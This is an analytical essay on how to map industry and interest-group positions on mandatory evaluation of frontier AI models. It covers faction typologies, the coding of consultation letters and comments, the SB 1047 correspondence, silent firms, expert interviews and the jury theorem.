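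The matrix also depends on the analyst's judgement. If OpenAI's September "gates" count as a power to stop a release, its scores with Anthropic and with the SAFE sponsors both double to 2/3. If the analyst merges "displaced on the same risks only" with "one national rulebook", Anthropic and Leading the Future agree 100 per cent. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that Anthropic has put $20 million into a group that opposes Leading the Future, so an analyst who finds full agreement between the two should re-examine the wording of the question.

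### Six factions as a check

Kate Gage's guide gives something to compare with the matrix. She runs the Higher Ground Institute and dated the current edition 6 November 2026. It draws on campaign-finance filings, election results and press reports, and she asks readers to send corrections. She describes each faction's beliefs, funders and internal quarrels:

- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law.
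- AI Safety fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for frontier developers.
- AI Ethics is most concerned with bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists, on the left, care chiefly about who controls the technology.
- MAGA Populists distrust Big Tech from the right.
- Pragmatists shape the text of bills.

This is an expert's classification, not a statistical one. For its typology of the American public, Pew Research Center asked 10,357 adults 30 questions and used a clustering method to form nine groups (*About the Political Typology*, 2026). Outsiders can check such a procedure more easily, but nobody could use it on about five frontier developers, some of which wouldn't fill in the form. Pew's online quiz also ignores how much people care about each issue, whereas Gage can at least see that an organisation is spending millions on one issue and nothing on another.

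The guide covers alliances across party lines well. Gage describes a "horseshoe coalition" in which Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders joined Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and the libertarian senator Rand Paul to defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. The right itself is split between what Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* calls "secular techno-libertarians and religious paleo-conservatives".

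These alliances may not last beyond the issue that produced them. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, has been looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), but that is no reason to expect libertarians to support his bill to pause AI development. Paul's opposition to the moratorium likewise shows that he wanted state laws to survive, but not how he would answer the other three questions. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* acknowledges that the AI sceptics' policy proposals are "sometimes vague" and mentions limits on chatbots for minors and on data centres. Much of the MAGA Populist faction may have no settled position on testing.

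The guide and the matrix give different results for Anthropic. Gage treats Anthropic's money as AI Safety money, and her September edition lists the Anthropic-funded Public First Action and Encode AI together as "pro-guardrails". But Encode signed the September letter, and in the matrix Anthropic scores 0/1 with the signatories. Neither result is wrong. The guide better predicts who will help whom in an election, while the matrix reflects a real difference over state law that could divide the safety faction in a negotiation. Only a little more evidence would be needed to change the matrix result, though, since the possible range for Anthropic and the signatories runs from 0 to 75 per cent.

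The factions also divide organisations that a map of positions has to treat as one. OpenAI's president funds the Tech Right's main committee. Some OpenAI staff support Dream NYC, which Gage lists among the allies of AI Safety, and her September edition lists an OpenAI employee as the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, an AI Populist group. Money from people at OpenAI has therefore reached three of the six factions, and the company, its president and its staff do not share one position. The AI Safety category is just as broad, since it includes both people who want to shut down frontier development and Anthropic, which develops frontier models.

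Pragmatists are the faction most likely to settle who tests and when, because they work on the bills. They spent no money on campaigns, so an edition organised around election spending contains little about them.

Research on American parties gives a more general reason to test any expert's list of camps against behaviour. In *Cooperating Factions*, Blum and Noel used party leaders' endorsements in presidential nominations to map the divisions inside each party. They found real divisions, but these generally didn't match the camps that most observers described. AI politics may be different, and a similar map built from joint letters and co-sponsored bills could show whether it is. The September letter would link Encode AI, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which a guide organised by belief would probably put in separate camps.

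## What public statements show, and what silence can mean

Joint letters, bills and policy papers are valuable evidence because anyone can check them. An analyst who writes "opposes testing before release" beside a company's name can point to the page, and its date shows which version of a bill the company had in mind. If a second analyst disagrees, the two can argue about the wording instead of about whose contacts are better. Legislators and journalists can also quote a statement back at the company that made it, so a company has some reason not to publish a position it expects to drop within months.

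Older documents can show positions that newer ones leave out. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, put 10,068 responses online. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), reports that Google asked in its response for "federal preemption of state-level laws that would affect frontier AI models". Demis Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 doesn't include Google's view of state law, so the map can take it from this response. The entry needs its own date, because Google wrote the response more than a year before the present bills.

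### Turning letters into scores

To get from a pile of letters to a map, an analyst needs a procedure that a stranger could repeat:

1. Choose the corpus before reading it, for example every response to one consultation. An analyst who gathers texts along the way will remember the striking ones.
2. Define the question. "Does the author want a law that makes an outsider test a frontier model before release?" works much better than "Is the author in favour of regulation?"
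3. Code each text with one of a few fixed answers, including "doesn't say", and write down a rule for awkward cases.
4. Give the same texts and rules to a second coder who hasn't seen the first one's answers.
5. Report how far the two agree, and publish the rules with the results.

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two people code 100 letters, each finds 80 in favour of a bill and 20 against, and they agree on 84. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because most letters get the same label anyway. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

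κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each coder called 20 letters hostile, but only 12 of those letters were the same. A low kappa is often due to a vague question, and making the question more precise may help more than replacing the coders.

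Careful coding of submissions can't correct for who chose to respond. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares three national AI consultations and attributes their very different mixes of respondents partly to how each government asked for input. Australia's consultation drew responses from 161 individuals, 106 firms and 65 non-profit groups. If 60 per cent of the submissions to a consultation favour testing, that may reflect the government's outreach as much as the country's opinion.

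### Five hundred answers to Brussels

The most careful study of positions on AI in a public consultation is *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024). It needed little coding because respondents had scored their own positions in a questionnaire, which the European Commission published with a white paper in 2020 while preparing what became the EU AI Act. The study started from the 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that didn't identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. About 40 per cent of those came from companies or business associations.

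Six of the Commission's questions asked how important various worries about AI were, such as that it might endanger safety or discriminate. Another six asked how important it was to have mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Answers ran from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Each organisation has one score for worries and one for requirements, each the plain average of its six answers. The table gives the scores predicted by the paper's regression models.

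| | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic bodies | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was clearly less worried and wanted laxer rules, but it still put mandatory requirements well towards the "very important" end of the scale. The gap was larger in countries with a strong commercial AI sector, where companies had more to gain. In a preprint of the same study, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) predicted a score of about 4.4 for a business in a country with the weakest AI sector and 4.1 in one with the strongest.

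Technology companies and their associations scored 4.06 on mandatory requirements and other businesses 4.22, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Tallberg and colleagues take this to mean that tech wanted rules as strict as other businesses did. The data show only that the survey didn't detect a difference. About a quarter of the 201 business respondents worked in tech, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. The result is also very weak evidence about the few companies that train frontier models.

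The scores have a more basic limit for mapping views on mandatory evaluation, because none of the six questions covered who should do the testing or whether release should wait for the result. A company could give accuracy requirements a 5 and still expect to check its own accuracy. The NGOs' average was so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly distinguish a group that wanted good records from one that wanted licensing.

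The free-text answers were more informative. PICUM, a network that campaigns for undocumented migrants, wrote that "a trusted external actor" should judge compliance, which answers the question of who tests. CCIA's European arm warned that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) would have "a chilling effect on innovation". That warning is not enough to fill in the empty liability column for CCIA in the American debate. It concerned one form of liability in a European proposal six years ago, and the American association could oppose strict liability and still accept ordinary negligence claims.

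The sample also leaves out the 460 anonymous contributions, 38 per cent of the total. If companies preferred to give their frank views anonymously, the averages would not include those views. Some of the 505 respondents skipped questions, so the main models use only 404 to 419 of them. Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge that organisations that did not take part in the consultation may have used other channels.

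### What American comments measure

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of comments, submitted to US agencies, and addresses a different question. The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of proposed rules and notices, for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. These dockets held 13,698 comments, of which the researchers kept 2,664 after removing those under two pages, duplicate campaign letters and files without usable text.

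Tran and colleagues then used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, and sorted it into research, law, government documents and websites. To check that people could do the task consistently, four of them first marked up six comments by hand, and agreed on where each citation began and ended with a kappa of 0.71. In comments of equal length, universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, and 3.3 times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

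This evidence doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes evaluation, because the researchers did not record which policies a comment endorsed. They still call businesses "issue advocates", meaning people who narrow a regulator's choices, because businesses cite less and rely on websites. The citations don't justify that label, since a company could cite three blog posts and still offer the regulator several options.

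The two-page rule would also be a mistake in a study of positions, because someone who writes only "make them test it first" has taken a clear position. The rule removed 10,452 comments, and individuals wrote at least 8,327 of them. It makes sense for finding evidence, since short comments rarely cite any.

Carvão and colleagues tried to classify the views in all 10,068 Action Plan comments. They had a language model sort each commenter into big tech, small tech or civil society and assign each one two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". In a trial, two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed on about 99 per cent of the institution types and 85 per cent of the worldviews. The researchers then used the cheaper model for all the comments and corrected a few errors by hand. They counted 16 comments from big tech, 249 from small tech and 9,318 from civil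 society, and discarded the other 485.

These totals are a poor basis for mapping support and opposition. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake, and the paper reports no test against human-coded comments. A comment beginning "AI has no place in the future of America" was discarded as unconstructive, although it firmly states opposition. The "civil society" category included private individuals, all trade associations and large non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase.

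The government's wording may also have skewed the results. It had asked for ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". The model's instructions were to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition, so a respondent who echoed the government's wording out of politeness could have received that label.

The same paper's close reading of 45 submissions is much more useful. IBM wanted voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory audits by outsiders. Anthropic wrote that if AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". Each statement gives a position on mandatory evaluation at a known date. The paper classifies IBM as a "Responsible AI Advocate", but few readers would guess from that label that IBM opposed mandatory audits.

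Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, analysed the same consultation with topic modelling, which treats clusters of words that tend to occur together as topics. Individuals wrote mostly about what AI was doing to people's lives, while other groups wrote about developing it, and the Action Plan resembled the private sector's list of topics more closely. This is better evidence of which issues each group prioritises than of what position it takes, since a union and a chip maker can both write at length about jobs and want opposite things.

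The Conference Board, a business research group, summarized the comments by reporting what "some firms" and "several respondents" wanted. Some wanted audits to be compulsory for high-risk systems and voluntary for the rest. An analyst can use a summary without names or counts to decide what to read next, but not to score any respondent.

### Scaling words, and asking a language model

Text scaling skips the codebook and estimates positions from word counts. One widely used program, Wordfish, assumes that

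log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

where λᵢⱼ is how often word j should appear in document i. The term αᵢ allows for the document's length and ψⱼ for how common the word is. The author's position is θᵢ, and βⱼ is how strongly the word separates one end of the scale from the other. If "burdensome" has a β of 0.5, an author at +1 should use it about 2.7 times as often as one at −1 in documents of equal length, because e raised to the power 0.5 × 2 is 2.7. The program finds the positions that best fit all the counts at once. It can't tell the analyst what the scale means, so a person has to look at the words at each end and decide.

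The political scientist Heike Klüver brought this method to EU lobbying. In 2015 Adriana Bunea and Raimondas Ibenskas argued in *European Union Politics* that it doesn't suit lobbyists' submissions. Party manifestos cover much the same subjects, but a lobby group may write only about the two clauses that affect its members, in technical language that its opponents share. The scale may then separate groups by what they write about instead of by what they want. Klüver replied in the same journal that the method can measure positions if researchers choose suitable texts, prepare them carefully and check the results against another measure.

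On AI, the objection seems stronger than the reply. Many people who answered the Action Plan consultation wrote about copyright, while technology firms wrote about energy and data centres. Wordfish would probably put the two groups far apart even if neither had mentioned testing. Yet "we support mandatory audits" and "we do not support mandatory audits" use nearly the same words. Klüver's check would catch such failures, but it requires a good number of hand-coded texts, which removes much of the saving in labour.

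*Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on public disputes over energy projects and found that it identified opposition better than support. The paper compared the model's labels with those of three annotators, who had marked 350 arguments about one project as for, against or neutral. For support, the F1 score combines the share of arguments labelled "for" that really were for the project with the share of supportive arguments the model found. On arguments by named actors, the model scored 0.94 for opposition, 0.73 for neutrality and 0.63 for support. It missed 40 per cent of the supportive arguments.

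A map with that error would make a proposal look less popular than it is. The figures may not apply to AI bills, and they come from GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. But they show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. An analyst should hand-code about a hundred letters on the bill in question and report the model's errors separately for supporters and opponents.

Tran and colleagues offer a sensible way to divide the work between a language model and people. They had a model sort 2,714 difficult citations by type, accepted only the half it marked as high-confidence, and sorted the rest by hand. In a sample of 623 accepted answers, 620 were right. But deciding whether a source is a news article is easier than deciding what a lobbyist wants, and their extraction step did noticeably worse at identifying authors' affiliations, with an F1 of 0.70. An affiliation error can attribute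 a correctly identified position to the wrong organization.

Automation is worthwhile for ten thousand comments, but it saves almost no time for five or so frontier developers, because one person needs only a few days to read what they have published on evaluation. With so few developers, a single misread letter would also change the map.

### The SB 1047 letters

California's SB 1047 shows how much can depend on one letter. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep a way to shut their models down and hire an auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

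Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 23 July under the heading "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Anthropic's main request was that the bill hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of letting the state enforce rules before any harm. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, while Google and Meta expressed concern in letters to Wiener, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

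An analyst might score support as +1 and opposition as −1, and count OpenAI, Google and Meta as opposed. The average for the four developers would then depend only on how the analyst reads Anthropic's heading.

| Score for Anthropic's July letter | Reason | Average of the four developers |
|---|---|---|
| +1, support | It would back a bill of this kind once amended | −0.5 |
| 0, conditional | Its answer depends on changes nobody has made yet | −0.75 |
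| −1, opposition | It didn't back the text then before the committee | −1 |

The industry looks divided under the first score and unanimous under the last. The case for −1 is better than the heading suggests, because many of the bill's supporters cared most about enforcement before harm. Yet recording plain opposition would hide the most useful fact in the letter, that amendments could change the company's answer. The best entry records both what the company thinks of the current text and which version it would accept.

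A month later the legislature had made some of the changes. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) fairly reported this as support with reservations, but a coder who then enters +1 gives a hesitant judgement the same weight as an endorsement.

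The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that it opposed the bill "as drafted" and asked for a veto, while accepting that government had an important role in regulating AI. "Oppose as drafted" and "support if amended" can describe the same position, though a coder who relies on the headings will put them at opposite ends of the scale. A better test is whether an organization names amendments that would satisfy it and revises its position when the legislature adopts them. Anthropic revised its position after the bill was amended. The Chamber objected that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work, and state amendments could have done little to address either objection.

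In 2025, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder California law that followed, it criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". This somewhat supports the harsher reading of the July letter, though Anthropic was by then recommending a different law and had a reason to stress the contrast. By June 2026 it was asking for compulsory independent evaluation. A coder who averaged the positions in all these documents would get one that Anthropic may never have held.

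### When a company publishes nothing

Coders can disagree about what a letter means, but they have much less to go on when a company says nothing. They should first check that it did say nothing. The list of 16 big technology companies that Carvão and colleagues used leaves out xAI, so a reader can't tell whether xAI was silent or was grouped with the small companies. A search of the archive would settle it. A company may also have answered a consultation at length without mentioning audits because it wrote about other topics.

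If a company really has said nothing about mandatory evaluation, it may not care. That is plausible for a bank that buys AI from others, but hardly plausible for a frontier developer whose next release could be delayed by an evaluation. A company that comments on copyright and energy but ignores a direct question about testing probably has other priorities. In that case, the map should show low salience and an unknown position.

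A company may also say little because its people disagree. If its policy team wants one federal rule and its product team fears delay, the company can end up issuing a vague statement or none. Public contradictions between executives and staff are a sign of this, but an analyst shouldn't treat one employee's view as the company's. Carvão and colleagues had to reclassify a comment that their model had attributed to Microsoft, because a Microsoft engineer had written it in a personal capacity. A divided company could also change its position quickly after one resignation.

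Many firms let a trade association speak for them, which is consistent with the heavier legal citation in associations' comments. The association needs a position that all its members can accept, so its position may be a compromise or the view of the most reluctant member. A firm can dislike that position and still pay its dues because it values the association's work on tax policy. The association's view therefore belongs under the association's own name, with a note that the firm is a member but no assumption that the firm agrees.

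Finally, silence can be strategic. A company that opposes a popular rule may let others take the blame for fighting it, or wait until the final text shows whether the fight is necessary. Strategic silence can also hide support. A developer that would welcome audits has a reason to keep quiet while the government buying its products is led by a president who has dismissed new guardrails. Companies may also tell legislators privately something different from what they publish, and only records of conduct can show that.

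Analysts often drop silent firms from the map or score them as neutral, and either choice can mislead. Suppose three of five developers publicly support a yearly audit (+1 each), while the other two say nothing but privately oppose it (−1 each). The true average is (3 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.2. Dropping the silent firms raises it to 1, and scoring them as zero raises it to 0.6. Reading more statements from the three firms that spoke publicly won't fix the error, because it comes from not knowing the other two firms' positions.

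It gets worse if the silent firms are the powerful ones. Give each of the three supporters a power of 10 and each of the silent firms 40, and weight the scores accordingly:

| Treatment of the two silent firms | Power-weighted average |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 30 ÷ 30 = +1 |
| Scored as neutral | 30 ÷ 110 = +0.27 |
| True position, opposed | (30 − 80) ÷ 110 = −0.45 |

Scoring silent firms as neutral and dropping them both now get the direction wrong. The neutral score also leads to bad tactics, because a small concession could win over a neutral company, while a determined opponent will take the concession and go on opposing. Dropping silent firms would be fairly harmless if there were hundreds of them and their silence were unrelated to their positions, but neither is true in frontier AI.

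It is better to keep the silent firm on the map, with its power and a guess at its salience, and leave its position blank. The result is then a range, as with the agreement matrix. For the five imaginary firms, it runs from −0.45 if the two silent firms oppose audits to +1 if they support them, so we can't tell from the published statements whether the industry on balance favours audits. A note beside each blank should give the places searched, the date and the most likely reason for the silence.

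It also helps to ask the company directly. "Do you support AI safety?" will get a stock answer, so the analyst has to ask about a specific version of the policy, such as whether the company would accept a yearly audit by a licensed verifier if stricter state laws stayed in force. If the company refuses to answer, the analyst at least knows it isn't silent just because nobody asked, and can put the same question to people who deal with the company.

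## What expert interviews add, and when agreement among experts misleads

People who deal with a company, such as congressional aides, trade-association lobbyists, government testers, reporters and former employees, often know things about it that an analyst can't learn by reading. When Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated in September over a power to block unsafe models, most of what the public learned came from aides and lobbyists. In an hour-long interview with one aide, an analyst could have asked which version of that power each senator would refuse and which clauses the drafters expected to trade away.

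A company's letter usually contains its opening demand. An expert who has negotiated with the company may also know its red line, the version of a rule it won't accept whatever it gets in return. Companies rarely publish their red lines, because an opponent who knows one can demand every concession short of it.

Interviews also help measure salience, or how much an actor cares about each issue. A developer may publish ten pages each on copyright, energy and audits, but its lobbyist knows which matters most to the chief executive. The analyst can ask the lobbyist to divide 100 points among the company's issues, which also produces the numbers that forecasting models need. Relations between actors are even harder to find in documents. Two groups that publish similar letters may have drafted them together or may never have met, and anyone involved can say which.

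Interviews can also help explain why a position changed. An analyst can tell from the documents when OpenAI moved towards evaluation "gates", but not whether the Hugging Face breach, the coming election or an internal argument caused the move. The cause matters to anyone who needs to know whether the change will last. Junior staff are often the best people to ask, because someone who worked on a policy every day may remember its history better than the executive who signed the letter.

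Even so, interviews are no substitute for reading. Beyers, Braun and colleagues (2014), in *Let's talk! On the practice and method of interviewing policy experts*, argue that researchers should check interviews and other records against each other, and that most of the work of a good interview project comes before the first interview.

### Asking a company, and asking about it

An analyst can interview a company's own representative or an expert informant, someone who knows about the company's position and power from dealing with it. The two give different kinds of answers, and a map should record them separately.

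A developer's head of policy knows the company's position better than anyone outside, but she also negotiates for it. If she thinks legislators will read the map, she has a reason to make the company sound firm on points it would concede, or more open to audits than it is. An informant at a trade association or in a Senate office has less reason to distort the answer, but much of what he knows is second-hand. If the head of policy says the company would accept a yearly audit and three Senate aides say its lobbyists are trying to remove the audit clause, the analyst should record both accounts rather than average them, because the conflict is an important finding.

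Former employees have inside knowledge and no longer speak for the company, but what they know goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI in July 2026 could have accurately described its policy at the time and still misled an analyst who used the description in October. People who leave over a disagreement may also be more willing to talk than those who leave for a better salary, so an analyst may hear mostly from those who were unhappy there.

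Current employees are difficult to interview for other reasons. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from even saying that the company has discussed an audit. Their knowledge may also be limited to their own role. A research scientist can explain what an evaluation would catch, but may never have heard the policy team discuss pre-emption, and may personally want rules that the policy team is working to defeat. The OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill shows how far an employee's position can be from the employer's.

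### A protocol for the interviews

The analyst should decide what kinds of people to approach before contacting anyone. For each developer, a good set would include someone who lobbies alongside it, someone who lobbies against it, an official who has dealt with it and a former employee. Analysts usually find more people by asking each interviewee to recommend others, but people tend to recommend those they agree with, so it helps to ask for someone who would disagree.

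Every interviewee should answer the same questions on the same short scale. A good question is "Which of these would Meta accept: voluntary testing only, a yearly audit, tests by a licensed body, or government approval before release?", with "don't know" allowed as an answer. Open conversation can follow and often produces the best material, but the fixed answers let the analyst compare a populist campaigner's views with a venture capitalist's.

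After each answer, the interviewer should ask how the informant knows. The informant may have attended a meeting, heard about it from someone who did, or worked out the answer from press coverage, and these are very different grounds for the same answer. The analyst should also record the specific meeting, person or article. This is tedious, and some informants will refuse to say, but without the record nobody can tell later whether five informants relied on five separate sources or shared some of them.

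The analyst should include a few questions whose answers are already known, such as whether Anthropic endorsed SB 53. An informant who gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong is doing no better than guessing. Answering them correctly is only weak evidence that the informant knows private positions, which are harder to know than public ones.

Most interviewees will want anonymity, which is hard to provide in a field with about five frontier developers. Even a description like "a policy lead at a frontier developer" nearly identifies the person. The analyst can publish only the type of institution and store names separately from answers, but then readers can't judge the informants for themselves. Publishing the number of separate sources behind each entry would partly make up for this.

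Finally, the interviewer shouldn't do the scoring alone. Two people who weren't in the room can score the transcripts with names removed, then compare results, as the coders of letters do. High agreement would show that they understood the informant, but the informant may still be wrong about the company.

### Seventy-seven experts on a European constitution

Political scientists who use interviews seldom report how far their informants agree with one another. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews* (Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos, 2005) does report this, for a project on the draft constitution of the European Union. In the autumn of 2003, shortly before the governments met to negotiate, researchers interviewed 77 experts about what 27 actors wanted. The actors were 25 current and future member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Between one and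 six experts covered each actor.

To choose the experts, the researchers asked academics to name the central people in each country's policy-making, asked those people to name the most knowledgeable experts, and approached the people named most often. When an actor had several experts, the researchers looked for people in different institutions. The questionnaire had 50 questions on 24 issues, and each question had two to five possible answers.

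Dorussen and colleagues used three measures of agreement. Raw agreement is the share of pairs of experts who gave the same answer. The version of kappa they reported works for more than two people and corrects for chance, as does Krippendorff's alpha, which calculates chance agreement slightly differently. Cyprus and Greece had one expert each, which left 25 actors to compare. These are some of the results:

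| Actor | Experts | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 96% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Parliament | 6 | 89% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Sweden | 3 | 86% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 76% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hungary | 2 | 59% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Average of 14 existing members | | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average of 9 joining countries | | 74% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Their first finding, that agreement was acceptable with some exceptions, is generous. They cite 0.8 as the customary standard for alpha and 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. Only nine of the 25 actors reach 0.667, and only Germany and Luxembourg reach 0.8. Sweden's alpha is low despite high raw agreement because chance alone would have produced many of the matches.

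Dorussen and colleagues also tested whether including the best expert increased agreement. The interviewers had picked a "leading expert" for each actor, based partly on intangibles such as how the person behaved in the interview. Among the 13 actors with at least three experts, leaving out the leading expert clearly reduced agreement in only three cases. In seven, some other expert agreed more with the group than the leading expert did. In Sweden and Portugal, the remaining experts agreed more without the leading expert. The researchers had conducted those two sets of interviews themselves and still trusted the leading experts, so they suggested that the others might have agreed on the wrong answer. They found it more worrying that a leading expert might have misrepresented the country's position for strategic reasons.

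For a stakeholder map, the most useful finding is that experts agreed more about the issues an actor cared about. Alpha was higher on the salient issues for 20 of the 25 actors, and much higher for 14. The category is loose, because one expert's mention was enough to count an issue as salient. Poland was an exception, even though newspapers had covered its demands on voting power at length. The experts may have disagreed about whether the Polish government meant what it said.

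Mandatory evaluation is highly salient to any frontier developer, which is a reason to expect experts to agree about developers' positions on it. But Dorussen and colleagues also point out that experts agree most when an actor has clear and well-publicised opinions, and those are the actors whose positions are easiest to learn without interviews. Experts would probably agree about Anthropic, which has published a framework, and disagree about Meta or xAI, roughly as the experts in that study agreed about Germany and disagreed about Hungary.

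Dorussen and colleagues acknowledge one large limit of their study. They measured whether the experts agreed, not whether the experts were right, and relied on a theorem to infer accuracy from agreement.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, each answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. The probability that the majority is right is the sum

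P = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, for x from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x people are right. If p is above one half, the majority does better than any one member, and adding members pushes P towards certainty.

Real experts aren't equally good, so Dorussen and colleagues give an example with three who are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378. The chances that exactly one of them is wrong are:

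- 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 if it is the weakest expert
- 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162 if it is the middle one
- 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if it is the best one

The total, 0.834, is higher than the average expert's 0.73 but lower than the best expert's 0.9. If the other two experts are as accurate as each other, the vote is more accurate than the best expert alone only when each of them is above 0.75. But it is hard to know who the best expert is, and the results for the "leading experts" suggest that agreement with the group won't identify that person.

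The theorem applies only if the question has few possible answers, because two people asked to place a company on a scale from 0 to 100 will almost never choose the same number. The experts must also answer honestly, be right more often than wrong on average, and reach their answers separately. The table shows what happens with five informants when the last two conditions fail.

| Five informants | Chance that the majority is right | Chance they are right when all five agree |
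|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right with probability 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.986 |
| All repeating one source that is right with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Independent, each right with probability 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.116 |

An analyst who hears the same answer from five experts can't tell from the answers alone which row applies. In the top row, unanimity is nearly conclusive. In the middle row, the analyst learns no more from five interviews than from one. In the bottom row, a unanimous panel is wrong almost nine times in ten, and a larger unanimous panel of the same kind would be wrong even more often.

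Unanimity among experts should raise some suspicion that they share a source. Five independent informants who are each right 70 per cent of the time will all give the same answer only about 17 per cent of the time, whereas five people repeating one source will always agree. Perfect agreement is therefore about six times as likely with a shared source as with independent ones. Even if only three of the five rely on the same briefing, those three always form the majority, so the majority answer is right 70 per cent of the time and the two independent informants can't change it.

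### Where AI informants get their information

In Washington AI policy, the same few companies give briefings on frontier models, fund some of the research and employ the people who understand the models. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. In ten interviews, experts described "academic capture", where companies steer research agendas or promote particular researchers. In nine, they described companies controlling what information officials receive.

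The jury theorem assumes that people judge independently, and shared funding and private events make experts less independent. If a developer funds two university centres, their researchers may learn its views at the same private event and, without any dishonesty, describe them in the same way to an interviewer. Nonprofit groups can share a funder too, and an analyst who interviews four people supported by one foundation has a less varied sample than the list of employers suggests.

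Selective briefing can do more damage, because it can make informants more likely to be wrong than right. If a company tells every visitor it welcomes audits while its lobbyists work to remove the audit clause, those visitors will all sincerely report the wrong position. Reputation can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Informants who relied on it would probably agree that Anthropic, not OpenAI, is the company that would rather have government testers, and they would be wrong.

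On some questions, nobody available to interview is well informed. If researchers had asked industry leaders in June what the White House would do next, the leaders might have agreed, but they would have been guessing, because they didn't know who was making the decisions.

The practical remedy is to count sources instead of people. Suppose an analyst asks five informants whether Meta would fight a rule that made release wait for the government's approval, and four say yes. Three of the four have read the same press reports that Meta refused to let the administration vet its models. The fourth heard it from a Meta lobbyist. The fifth, who says no, is a former employee who took part in an internal discussion. The four who say yes have only two sources between them, and the dissenter is the only informant with first-hand knowledge. The analyst should ask the dissenter for details before writing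 anything down because, as Dorussen and colleagues remark, one expert may be right and all the others wrong.

### How many insiders have the AI studies reached?

Researchers have been asking AI experts about governance for several years. For mapping who wants mandatory evaluation, the number of experts they reached matters less than how many of them worked for the companies it would cover, and in what jobs.

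The broadest early attempt was a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. In spring 2023, they sent 92 experts up to 50 statements on good practice for developers of artificial general intelligence, by which they meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI developers. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed that developers should commission outside audits of their models, so at most one of those 25 did not agree.

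The respondents agreed that companies should follow these practices, not that a law should require them, so their answers don't show that the industry supports mandatory evaluation. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since nobody had to say who would choose the auditor or what would follow a bad result. They also say that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They invited the same 92 people to a workshop on how to put such practices into effect, where they reminded the 21 who came to fill in the survey. Anyone who answered afterwards had just spent an hour discussing the subject with other respondents.

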